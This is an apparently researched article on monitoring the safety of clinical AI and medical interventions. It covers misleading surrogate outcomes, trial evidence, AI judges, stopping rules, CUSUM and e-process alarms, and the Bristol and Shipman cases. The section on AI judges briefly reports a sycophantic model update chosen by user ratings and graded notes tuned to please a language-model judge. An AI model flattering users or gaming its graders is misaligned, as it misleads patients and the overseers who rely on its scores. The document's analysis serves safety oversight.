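Staff filed only 12 safety reports, the internal equivalent of incident reports to regulators. Seven came from the group with the tool and five from the other, and each group had one death. The physicians rated about half of all visits as containing a treatment error, so the safety reports covered almost none of the errors, though most of the errors probably did little harm.

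If Penda had counted patients seeking care elsewhere as a sign of failure, overprescribing would have looked like an improvement. Of the patients who received an inappropriate drug, 7.9% later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. Some patients probably went elsewhere for a drug that their clinician had rightly refused.

In most pilots, these data are scattered. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which tracks totals over days or weeks, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. A physician who reverses one renewal in real time cannot know that five colleagues reversed renewals of the same drug that morning. In Utah, Doctronic has the software's logs, pharmacists know which renewals they questioned, and hospitals know who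 was admitted. Somebody has to combine these records to see the pattern.

### When an early measurement can stand in for survival

A surrogate outcome is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, because the surrogate changes sooner or is easier to count. A good surrogate must do more than correlate with death.

Suppose high blood pressure doubles a person's yearly risk of death from 1% to 2%, and software that chooses tablets cuts the share of patients with high blood pressure from 40% to 20%. Among 10,000 patients, yearly deaths should fall from 140 to 120. But if the software does this by favouring a drug that damages the kidneys and adds 0.4 percentage points to everyone's risk, 160 people die. That is 20 more than before, even though blood pressure has improved and patients with lower blood pressure still live longer than the rest.

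Blood pressure fails as a surrogate here because it does not carry the intervention's whole effect. Let D stand for death, S for the surrogate and T for whether a person received the intervention. S can replace D only if it predicts death and

P(D | S, T) = P(D | S)

People with the same value of the surrogate must have the same risk of death with or without the intervention. In the example, patients with normal blood pressure had a 1% risk before the software arrived and a 1.4% risk afterwards.

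Checking this condition requires data on deaths, which the developer hoped not to wait for. Developers can use evidence from earlier trials that followed people until enough had died, but that evidence applies only if the new intervention affects the body, or the clinic, in the same way as the earlier ones.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

People whose hearts produce many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs worked for every participant by the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats. The investigators then randomly assigned participants to a drug or a placebo.

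NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.4. Abnormal heart rhythms killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs apparently suppressed mild irregularities while causing fatal ones, though the investigators could not explain how.

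Less serious events gave no warning of the harm, because fainting, repeat heart attacks and dangerous but non-fatal rhythms were about equally common in the two groups. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), drug-company records on more than 3,000 patients contained no indication of the harm either. This is probably because the records had no placebo group for comparison.

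Flecainide is still in use for some patients. It is the drug that Utah's AI policy office proposed removing from Doctronic's list.

### A machine that corrected breathing

Many people with heart failure have central sleep apnoea, in which the brain repeatedly stops sending the signals that drive breathing during sleep. They tend to die sooner than heart failure patients without it, which made apnoea an obvious target for treatment.

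*Sleep-Disordered Breathing* describes a trision in which 258 such patients slept with a mask that supplied air at steady pressure or received ordinary care. Breathing interruptions fell by 21 an hour with the mask and by two in the control group, and the mask also improved heart function and walking distance. Survival did not improve, but a later analysis found that patients whose apnoea had largely gone lived longer than untreated patients. In *Adaptive servo-ventilation for sleep-disordered breathing in patients with heart failure*, Bradley, Logan and colleagues recount how this led researchers to expect that a device able to eliminate apnoea would save lives. The evidence was weak, because patients who respond well to a treatment may have been healthier from the start.

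An adaptive servo-ventilation device tracks each breath and adjusts the air pressure all night without anyone approving the changes. Early studies reported short-term improvements in symptoms and physiology, according to *Patterns of adaptive servo-ventilation settings in a real-life multicenter study*.

The SERVE-HF trial then randomly assigned 1,325 patients to ordinary treatment with or without the device. *Adaptive Servo-Ventilation for Central Sleep Apnea in Systolic Heart Failure* (2015) reports the results. All the patients started with at least 15 breathing interruptions an hour, and after a year those with the device averaged 6.6. But NEJM Journal Watch reports that 34.8% of the device group died, against 29.3% of the control group, or about 36 excess deaths. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' risk of dying at any given time, was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to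 1.55) for all deaths and 1.34 for deaths from heart and circulatory disease.

The trial's main outcome would not have revealed this. It combined deaths with life-saving heart procedures and unplanned admissions for heart failure. At least one of these happened to 54.1% of patients with the device and 50.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Trials often add admissions to deaths because the larger number of events gives more statistical power. But if an intervention raises deaths and has less effect on admissions, combining the two makes the increase in deaths harder to detect.

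Other measurements gave little more warning. The distance patients could walk in six minutes fell in both groups, and it fell more in those with the device, but nobody could have inferred a rise in deaths from that. Dangerous heart rhythms were one suspected cause of the deaths. *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients* examined overnight heart recordings from 312 participants and found no clear difference between the groups.

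A later trial by Bradley and colleagues tested a device with a different algorithm in 731 patients. The device cut breathing interruptions from about 43 an hour to around three. Of the 356 patients with the device, 76 died, compared with 88 of the 375 without it (hazard ratio 0.89, interval 0.66 to 1.21). Among patients with central apnoea, the hazard ratio was 0.74, with a wide interval of 0.44 to 1.23. If the two devices had the same effect on deaths, results as far apart as 0.74 and SERVE-HF's 1.28 would occur about one time in 20.

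The first device's algorithm therefore plausibly caused the deaths, though this is unproven. *The Intersection of Cardiology and Sleep Medicine* mentions the same possibility and adds that the cause is still not fully understood. If the algorithm was responsible, two versions of a device's software can control apnoea equally well while only one of them kills people, so good apnoea readings after a software update would not prove that the update was safe.

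### Watching frail patients at home

Hospital visits can also mislead, although they are much more closely related to death than an apnoea reading is. Chavannes, Du Puy and Bai (2015), in *Suggestions for health information technology trials for respiratory disorders*, discuss a trial of home telemonitoring that Paul Takahashi and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published in 2012. The trial enrolled 205 older adults with several chronic illnesses and a high risk of hospital admission. One group reported measurements and symptoms daily and could talk to staff by video, while the other received usual care.

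Over a year, 63.7% of the monitored patients and 57.3% of the others were hospitalized or visited an emergency department, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.35). But 14.7% of the monitored patients died, compared with 3.9% of the others (about 15 and 4 deaths; P = 0.008).

The investigators speculated that automated treatment rules had led to unnecessary and sometimes invasive procedures, but this remains unconfirmed. With only 19 deaths, the true increase, if there was one, was probably much smaller than fourfold. In heart failure, by contrast, *Effects of Different Telemonitoring Strategies on Chronic Heart Failure Care* pooled 21 trials with 10,536 patients and found 15% fewer deaths with telemonitoring (relative risk 0.85, interval 0.76 to 0.94). There were signs of publication bias, so the real benefit may be smaller, but telemonitoring clearly does not increase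 deaths in general.

Even so, a monitor who tracked only hospital visits in the Mayo trial would have had no reason to look further. More than half of the patients in each group visited a hospital, so several extra visits would hardly have changed the total. Patients who die early also stop going to hospital, which lowers the count in the group with more deaths.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two radiologists. In early results, AI helped radiologists find more cancers with 44% less reading work.

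Finding more cancers is a doubtful surrogate for saving lives. Some of the extra tumours might never have made anyone ill, and software that is good at finding harmless tumours could still miss dangerous ones. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings, are a better test. They include tumours that the screening missed and fast-growing ones that appeared afterwards.

Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. If the software had been missing many dangerous tumours, interval cancers should have become more common, so the result is good evidence against a large harm but weaker evidence of a benefit. Deaths from breast cancer will take many more years to count.

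Interval cancers are still a surrogate for deaths, but they are closely linked to how a bad screening programme would kill. A missed tumour harms a woman because it grows for longer before anyone finds it. The apnoea reading in SERVE-HF had no such direct link to whatever killed the patients.

### From fewer errors to healthier patients

Clinical errors are a common surrogate in studies of medical software. At Penda, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

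Korom and colleagues did not find a matching improvement in patients' health. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

The physicians were also rating notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where a longer note can most easily be mistaken for better care. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

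The later randomised trial also found better decisions on paper without a detectable fall in treatment failures. Errors may still matter, because treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, so most of the errors physicians identify cannot lead to a failure within two weeks. If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, by 13%, a trial would need roughly 85,000 patients to detect the change, almost nine times as many as this one enrolled. For now, nobody can convert Korom and colleagues' estimate of 29,000 treatment errors avoided each year at Penda into a number of people spared illness.

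### How often clinicians followed harmful advice

A fall in total errors can hide new errors that the tool introduces. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, looked for such errors in 1,469 visits to Penda clinics between July and September 2024. Clinicians were then using an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when they clicked a button.

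This is the study mentioned earlier that found harmful advice in 115 visits. Its physician panel had major concerns about 37 of them, and inappropriate drugs were the most common problem. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, together 58% of the 115. They were much less likely to act on good advice. They used it to remove or reduce a risk in their original notes in 118 visits (67 fully and 51 partly), or 22% of the cases in which the tool offered such help.

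This contrast may be less alarming than it looks. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. When the researchers re-examined the cases of major concern, they found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who ignored the tool and kept a bad plan could therefore count as having followed harmful advice, even though the tool had only failed to correct an existing mistake.

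Agweyu and colleagues found no patients harmed by the advice. By the rule of three, 67 cases without an injury exclude only an injury rate above about 4.5%. The clinicians' own notes were a much larger source of risk, since the panel had safety concerns about 547 of them (37%) before the tool gave any advice.

The results also depend on who reviews the visits. Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 visits with this version of the tool and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough information to assess. If the true rate had been the panel's 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000. The staff were almost certainly applying a more lenient standard, unless the tool's advice had become much worse in the meantime. Even within the panel, one physician accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns. A rise or fall in reported harmful advice therefore means little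 unless similar reviewers apply the same definitions throughout.

### Before the outcomes arrive

A monitor often has to judge a system weeks or months before anyone knows whether its decisions were right. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this the blind period and lists seven kinds of substitute signal:

- shifts in the system's scores
- shifts in its inputs
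- the model's uncertainty about its own answers
- disagreement between different models
- signs from daily operations
- estimates of how many outcomes are still to come
- automated stand-ins for the true outcomes

Solozobov tested three of these kinds of signal on a set of about 590,000 card transactions used in fraud research. He inserted artificial changes into the data and withheld the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The combined signals detected every change that altered the inputs, but failed when only the inputs' relationship to fraud changed.

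A better test of inputs could not have solved this. If the mix of patients stays the same, so does the mix of the software's outputs. Anything a monitor calculates from inputs and outputs will then look the same as it would if nothing were wrong, so the test's power is no higher than its false alarm rate. For example, a manufacturer might change a tablet so that the usual dose raises potassium more than before. The same kinds of patient would request the same renewals, and the software's logs would look normal while people fell ill.

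Some monitoring tools estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, and its confidence has been reliable in the past, about 90 should be right. But Solozobov warns that this method usually overestimates accuracy once the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, which is when a correct estimate is most important.

The renewal service could collect some true outcomes early by phoning 200 randomly chosen patients each week or testing their blood. It could also correct for records that have not arrived. If 60% of emergency admissions usually reach the database within a month, and it holds 12 admissions from last month, the true number is probably about 20. This correction works only if hospitals are reporting at their usual speed.

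### AI judges

Reviewing cases by hand is slow, so developers increasingly give some of the work to AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. Clinicians could read only a tiny fraction of these. A judge can read them all and flag cases for a person to check, which makes it possible to notice rare errors within days.

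At Penda, two OpenAI models also rated the notes, and their ratings agreed with the physicians' ratings slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other. But the models' ratings showed 19–22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians had been adjusting their notes to satisfy one language model, and other language models may rate the same features highly.

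Judges are worst at noticing omissions, such as when the software's note leaves out a doctor's instruction to go to an emergency department if chest pain returns. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs were good at spotting false additions but did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. In a study of software for children's care, judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

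High agreement with clinicians can hide this weakness. If five notes in 100 are unsafe and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time but catches none of the unsafe notes. Developers therefore need to report the share of unsafe cases the judge caught. Adding more judges may not help much, because different models often make the same mistakes.

A judge that checks only the final answer can also miss dangerous decisions made along the way. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 medical cases step by step and had AI systems make decisions at each stage, with no real patients at risk. In the 96 cases from a Chinese hospital, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Many of these decisions left out urgent treatment. The AI judge disagreed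 with the clinicians more about potential harm than about anything else they rated, so it was least reliable on the rating that matters most for safety monitoring.

The main check on a judge is for clinicians to review a random sample of the cases it passed, because the cases it flagged can't show what it missed. If clinicians read 300 passed notes and find none unsafe, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the unsafe share at about 1%. At a million passed notes a week, that could still be up to 10,000 unsafe notes, so high-risk cases need a separate, larger sample. The clinicians should not see the judge's verdict first, because wrong suggestions from AI can sway even experts. In one study of mammogram reading, such suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

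The judge can change as well. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%. Someone who saw only the totals might have thought the software had suddenly become dangerous. A developer can check whether the judge has changed by regularly giving it the same set of clinician-graded cases and seeing whether its grades change. The developer also needs clinicians to grade new cases, because the old ones will gradually stop resembling those of current patients.

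The risk grows when developers use a judge's scores to choose between versions of a system, as OpenAI did with user ratings before releasing the sycophantic update. In one experiment that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence, as scored by the judge, by 25 percentage points, but it also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend that independent clinicians compare the old and new versions on cases not used in development, without knowing which version produced which answer.

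## Stopping rules and how they are calculated

A stopping rule sets in advance how bad a monitored count must get before the pilot stops. Without one, people who want the system to succeed can keep waiting for another month of data, and people who distrust it can act on the first bad week.

If a pilot stops whenever an ordinary 5% significance test gives a significant result at an interim analysis (a planned look at the accumulating results), each extra look raises the chance of a false alarm about a harmless system. That chance is 5% with one look and, if the looks are equally spaced, 8.3% with two, 12.6% with four, 19% with ten, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. Half of these false alarms suggest harm and half suggest benefit. The chance grows more slowly than it would over separate experiments, because each look includes all the earlier data, but it rises with every look added.

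Klim McPherson warned doctors about this problem in a short 1974 note. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits the note with laying the groundwork for modern methods. In *The Art of Statistics*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes the limiting case, in which anyone who keeps testing at a fixed level will eventually find "significant" harm, even if there is none.

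### Boundaries for a few planned looks

If a committee knows roughly how often it will check the data, it can use a stricter threshold at each check so that the total risk of a false alarm stays at 5%. There are three standard methods. Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold every time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. The Haybittle–Peto rule requires a result three standard deviations from the expected one at every check before the last, which leaves the final test almost unchanged.

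The table applies them to the invented blood-pressure pilot, with 25 deaths expected each quarter and four looks in the year. Each cell gives the threshold in standard deviations and, in brackets, the number of excess deaths needed to reach it.

| Look | Expected deaths so far | Ordinary 5% test | Pocock | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25 | 1.96 (10) | 2.36 (12) | 3.00 (15) | 4.05 (21) |
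| 6 months | 50 | 1.96 (14) | 2.36 (17) | 3.00 (22) | 2.86 (21) |
| 9 months | 75 | 1.96 (17) | 2.36 (21) | 3.00 (26) | 2.34 (21) |
| 12 months | 100 | 1.96 (20) | 2.36 (24) | 1.98 (20) | 2.02 (21) |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires the same number of excess deaths, 21, to stop the pilot at every look. Pocock's rule requires 12 in the first quarter and 24 by the end of the year. To keep the same power as a single test, a trial with four looks may need about 20% more patients under Pocock's rule and about 2% more under the O'Brien–Fleming rule.

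These thresholds assume equally spaced looks, but committees meet when their members are free. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced, allows for irregular timing. The designers choose a curve that sets how much of the 5% the trial may have used by the time any given share of the expected deaths has occurred. When half the expected deaths have occurred, the trial has used only 0.3 percentage points on an O'Brien–Fleming-type curve, compared with 3.1 on a Pocock-type curve. If the first look comes at that point, the O'Brien–Fleming-type curve gives a threshold of 2.96. If the committee first meets earlier, after 40% of the expected deaths, the threshold rises to 3.36.

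The error budget is valid only if the results don't influence when the committee meets. If the committee calls an extra meeting because the last figures looked bad, it adds another opportunity for a chance result to trigger a stop, which the spending curve does not account for.

### A looser rule for harm

Trials usually require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. A trial that stops for benefit has to persuade doctors elsewhere to change what they do, so its evidence should be about as strong as if it had run to the end. To stop for harm, investigators only have to establish that exposing more people is no longer justified. They can do that without proving beyond reasonable doubt that the system kills, particularly if its benefits are unproven.

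Suppose the software in the invented pilot raises deaths by half. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary then has about a 10% chance of stopping the pilot at the three-month look, and a Pocock boundary has about a 55% chance. A looser rule that stops at 1.64 standard deviations, or nine excess deaths, has about a 74% chance. The Yale kidney-alert trial's limit for harm, P = 0.005 at the halfway point, was almost exactly the O'Brien–Fleming value, so stopping for harm required evidence as strong as trials usually require to stop for benefit.

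The looser rule would also stop about 12% of harmless systems during the year, compared with 2.5% under Pocock's. Most of these mistakes would affect systems that make no difference to deaths, since a system that cut deaths by a tenth would have only about a 2% chance of being stopped. But a system with no effect on deaths may still be useful, for example by letting people without a doctor renew their tablets.

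Early stopping also exaggerates the effect. *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety*, part of an online guide to trial design, makes this point about trials that stop for benefit, and it applies to harm as well. If a pilot stops at its first look with 21 more deaths than the 25 expected, the apparent rise is 84%, even if the true rise is 50%.

### Monitoring after every death

Monitors who receive a pilot's death records every day have no reason to wait for a quarterly meeting to assess them. They can update the evidence with each new record by using the sequential probability ratio test, which statisticians developed in the Second World War to check armaments production.

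The monitor compares two explanations of the deaths so far. In one, the system is harmless and deaths follow a Poisson distribution with mean E, so the probability of seeing exactly O deaths is e^(−E) E^O / O!. In the other, the system multiplies the risk by R, so the mean is RE. Dividing the second probability by the first cancels most of the terms and leaves

likelihood ratio = R^O × e^(−(R − 1)E)

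Its logarithm is the monitor's score:

score = O ln R − (R − 1)E

Each death raises the score by ln R, and the score falls as time passes. The monitor signals harm when the score crosses an upper boundary and can rule out the suspected harm when it crosses a lower one. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) gives the boundaries as approximately ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the chance of a false alarm and β is the chance of missing the harm. This test needs the fewest observations on average among tests with error rates no larger than these.

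If a larger pilot has 15 deaths a month where ten are expected, and the monitor tests for a relative risk of 1.5, the score rises by 15 × 0.405 − 0.5 × 10, or about 1.08, a month. With α at 1%, the upper boundary is about ln 100, or 4.6. The score crosses it after about 4.3 months, by which time the software has caused 21 deaths. If the monitor updates the score only at the end of each month, the score crosses the boundary at the end of the fifth, after 25 excess deaths.

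The choice of R matters because the true rise is unknown when monitoring starts. The next table gives the average result for the same pilot with two choices of R.

| True rise in deaths | Monitor set for R = 1.5 | Monitor set for R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Score falls | Score falls slowly |
| 20% | Score falls | Signal after 25 months, 49 excess deaths |
| 50% | Signal after 4.3 months, 21 excess deaths | Signal after 6.3 months, 31 excess deaths |
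| 100% | Signal after 1.5 months, 15 excess deaths | Signal after 2.8 months, 28 excess deaths |

A monitor set for a 50% rise will usually clear software that raises deaths by 20%, because its score rises on average only if deaths increase by more than 23%. This margin also makes false alarms less likely when the baseline is slightly too low. A monitor set for a 20% rise can detect the milder harm but takes longer to detect a severe one.

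### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

The sequential test has a serious weakness in a long pilot. If the software is harmless for a year, the score falls to about −11. If an update then starts killing people, the score has to climb back from there before the test can signal. That takes nearly 15 months, during which there are 74 excess deaths. Adding a lower boundary does not help, because the score would have crossed it after about five months, and monitoring would have ended with the software declared safe.

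The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + O ln R − (R − 1)E)

Here O and E are the observed and expected deaths since the last update. The monitor now takes an average of at most about 4.3 months to detect the faulty update, no matter how long the software was harmless before it.

The drawback is recurring false alarms. Each time the score returns to zero, it has another chance to reach the boundary through random variation, so even a harmless system will eventually trigger the alarm. In this example, a CUSUM with its boundary at ln 100 would raise a false alarm about once every ten years. Designers therefore choose the boundary based on the average time between false alarms.

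Risk adjustment uses a statistical model to estimate each patient's risk of death, p. If the suspected harm multiplies the odds of death by R, a patient who dies changes the score by ln R − ln(1 + (R − 1)p), and one who survives changes it by −ln(1 + (R − 1)p). When p is small, ln(1 + (R − 1)p) is close to (R − 1)p, and summing the changes over all patients gives the earlier formula. With R at 1.5, the death of a patient with a 1% risk adds 0.40 to the score, compared with 0.18 for a patient with a 50% risk.

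Adjusting for the severity of patients' illness makes a unit that takes the sickest patients less likely to look dangerous merely because more of them die. But the adjustment depends on honest and consistent records. If the new software prompts doctors to record more diagnoses, patients will look sicker on paper, expected deaths will rise, and the score may stay low even if the software is causing deaths.

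A test on real records suggests that the method gives sensible results. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the risk-adjusted sequential test to 23,020 coronary bypass admissions in Massachusetts to find hospitals where the odds of death had doubled. In 83 hospital-years, the method signalled six times at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five cases at two hospitals.

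### Betting against the system

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when anyone checks it. The likelihood ratio in the worked example is an e-process. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets, at fair odds, that the software is harmful. In a month with ten expected deaths, 15 deaths multiply the gambler's money by 2.95, and ten deaths multiply it by 0.39. If the software is harmless, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, however they decide when to quit.

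If the software is harmless, a gambler who plans to quit at £100 has at most a 1% chance of getting there, because otherwise the expected final amount would be more than the original £1. In general, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

So a committee can meet early after a worrying death, or extend the pilot, without recalculating its threshold. It can also test for more than one size of harm. If the gambler puts 50p on a 50% rise and 50p on a 20% rise, either bet has to grow 200-fold to reach £100 by itself. Detecting a true 50% rise then takes about 24 excess deaths instead of 21, a small increase that lets the committee detect the milder harm too. The CUSUM has no such guarantee against false alarms, because resetting the score to zero is like giving the gambler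 new money after every loss.

The freedom to look at the data at any time reduces statistical power. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a two-group treatment trial with 20 equally spaced looks. Uncorrected tests gave false alarms in 13–15% of trials, against a target of 2.5%. Among the methods that met the target, an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary detected a real effect 86.1% of the time and an e-process 72.3%, so the e-process missed about twice as many real effects. The e-process had the advantage when the simulated committee monitored continuously.

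Sokolova and Sokolov reasonably recommend e-processes when looks are frequent or unplanned, and the older boundaries when the schedule is fixed. Their simulations concern benefit, but the trade-off should be similar for harm. An e-process is more useful for a pilot that gets death records daily than for one whose committee meets only twice.

In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) simulated antibiotic approval under a scheme in which a regulator subsidises trials and uses e-values to judge the results as they accumulate. The scheme produced over 35% more social benefit than standard trials. Those trials had no interim looks, however, so the result does not show that e-values do better than a Pocock or O'Brien–Fleming boundary.

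The best evidence against relying on the guarantee is Han and Qu's *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), which used an alarm of this kind to detect changes in AI forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. If the alarm's assumptions had held, it should have gone off in at most about seven of 135 runs on uncorrupted data, but it went off in all of them. On artificial data that met the assumptions, the same alarm went off in at most one of 60 runs.

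The guarantee Han and Qu tested holds only if the order of the observations carries no information, but in their data each observation resembled the one before. Their software also adjusted itself after each alarm, and in the worst case these adjustments made its forecasting errors at least 12 times as large. Death counts usually depend less on one another than overlapping forecasts do, so the result does not show that e-processes fail on them. But deaths do cluster in flu seasons and heatwaves. If a monitor's baseline is ten deaths a month and winter brings 14 a month for three months, the gambler's £1 grows to nearly £8 even though the system has harmed no one.

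A health service can check this before the pilot starts by running the alarm on several years of records that predate the software. If the alarm goes off more often than the theory allows, the service needs to correct the expected numbers before anyone relies on the guarantee.

### When alarms would have sounded for Bristol and Shipman

Statisticians have tested these methods on real harm from two British scandals, neither of which involved software. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many children died after heart surgery in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998.

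Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the test to both sets of records. For Bristol, they examined operations on babies under one and found that the alarm could have sounded after publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, which recorded results across the country. Statistical evidence to the Bristol Inquiry showed excess deaths in open-heart operations from 1988 to March 1995, so the alarm would have come some years after the harm began but well before it ended.

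The number of children who would have died by then can only be estimated. According to the inquiry's evidence, around half of all deaths after open-heart surgery from 1991 were excess deaths, so mortality had roughly doubled. A test for a doubling crosses ln 100 after about 12 excess deaths and the stricter boundary of ln 10,000 after about 24. Between one and two dozen more children than expected would therefore probably have died before the alarm, plus any who died while the hospital waited for national figures.

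For Shipman, the records are the death certificates he signed for patients aged 65 and over who died at home or in his practice. By 1979 he had signed 40, when 25.3 would have been expected. By 1984 he had signed 105, against an expected 59.2. With R set at 2, that gives a score of 13.6, enough to pass a boundary that allows one false alarm in 500,000. For women alone, the alarm would have sounded in 1985. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) puts the alarm at the end of 1985, by which time he had killed 64 of his confirmed victims.

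Spiegelhalter estimates that investigating and prosecuting Shipman in 1984 could have saved about 175 lives. This assumes that investigators would have found the murders and that someone had the data, but nobody collected mortality rates for individual family doctors. The result also depends heavily on which records the monitor uses. With a different data source and comparison group, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues found that the alarm would not have sounded until 1997, a year before Shipman's arrest.

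### False alarms across many sites

Any system monitoring Shipman would also have monitored Britain's other family doctors, about 25,000 in all. Testing each one once, with a 5% false-positive rate, would have flagged about 1,250 innocent doctors.

The same problem arises when a health service gives a system to many hospitals. Suppose 150 units use it and each has a rule with a 1% risk of a false alarm in a year. If the system is harmless, the service should expect 1.5 false alarms a year, and there is a 78% chance of at least one. (With 135 hospital trusts and 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures, a 0.1% risk for each combination could produce up to 17 chance alerts a year in England's national system, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*.)

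The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted risk of a false alarm among the units. To keep the total at 1%, each of the 150 units needs a boundary of ln 15,000 instead of ln 100. The higher boundary reduces false alarms at safe units but delays detection of a dangerous one. In the worked example, a unit with a 50% rise in deaths would reach it after 8.9 months and 44 excess deaths, about twice as many as with the ln 100 boundary.

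An approach with smaller drawbacks is to limit the false discovery rate, the share of flagged units that are in fact harmless. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how regulators in England did this when monitoring over 200,000 mortality indicators at once. Without such a limit, the rate can be high. HealthGrades, an American rating company, gave one or five stars to any hospital outside a range that should contain 90% of average hospitals. The paper calculates that between a third and a half of the hospitals given those ratings were probably ordinary.

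False alarms can come from a real excess of deaths with an innocent cause, as well as from chance. In a feasibility study for the Shipman Inquiry, researchers at Imperial College London ran a CUSUM on 1,009 family doctors and flagged 12, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. A later pilot immediately found a doctor with even higher mortality than Shipman, who worked in a seaside town full of retirement homes and helped dying patients stay out of hospital. A stricter boundary would not have cleared that doctor, because the excess was real.

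Monitors can allow for such differences by widening the expected range to match how much ordinary sites vary, which statisticians call adjusting for overdispersion. Imperial's researchers did this too, since death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages. But a wider range lets a bad site do more harm before it stands out.

An automated system can produce the same fault in every unit at once, so a monitor should also combine data from all units. Suppose an update raises deaths by 10% in all 150 units, each with ten expected deaths a month. Each unit would have one extra death a month, which would go unnoticed. A combined score set to detect a 10% rise would cross ln 100 in about 19 days, after about 95 excess deaths, or fewer than one per unit. Separate scores are still necessary to catch a harm confined to a few units.

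### A working rule in Swedish intensive care

A Swedish trial that began in November 2025 shows how a monitoring system of this kind can work with existing records. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)* (Larsson, Valadkhani and colleagues, 2026) sets out its protocol. The trial tests a change in clinical practice, not software. Intensive care units cut back on routine blood tests and chest X-rays, and the researchers check whether this raises 30-day mortality by as much as three percentage points from a baseline of 18%. The stepped-wedge trial covers 37 units, which treat about 53% of Sweden's adult intensive care patients.

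Data on deaths come from the national intensive care register, which is linked to the population register. Each month, two senior intensive care doctors who are not trial investigators receive 30-day mortality for every unit, along with readmissions, length of stay and time on a ventilator. They know which units have switched. They can recommend stopping the trial or pausing one unit, but the principal investigator and steering committee decide.

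A review starts if a unit's mortality since switching rises above the 95% range predicted from its own past figures for the same calendar months. It also starts if mortality differs by more than three percentage points between all patients treated under the new routine and all those treated under the old one. Neither trigger halts anything automatically. The doctors may also contact a unit if another safety measure worsens.

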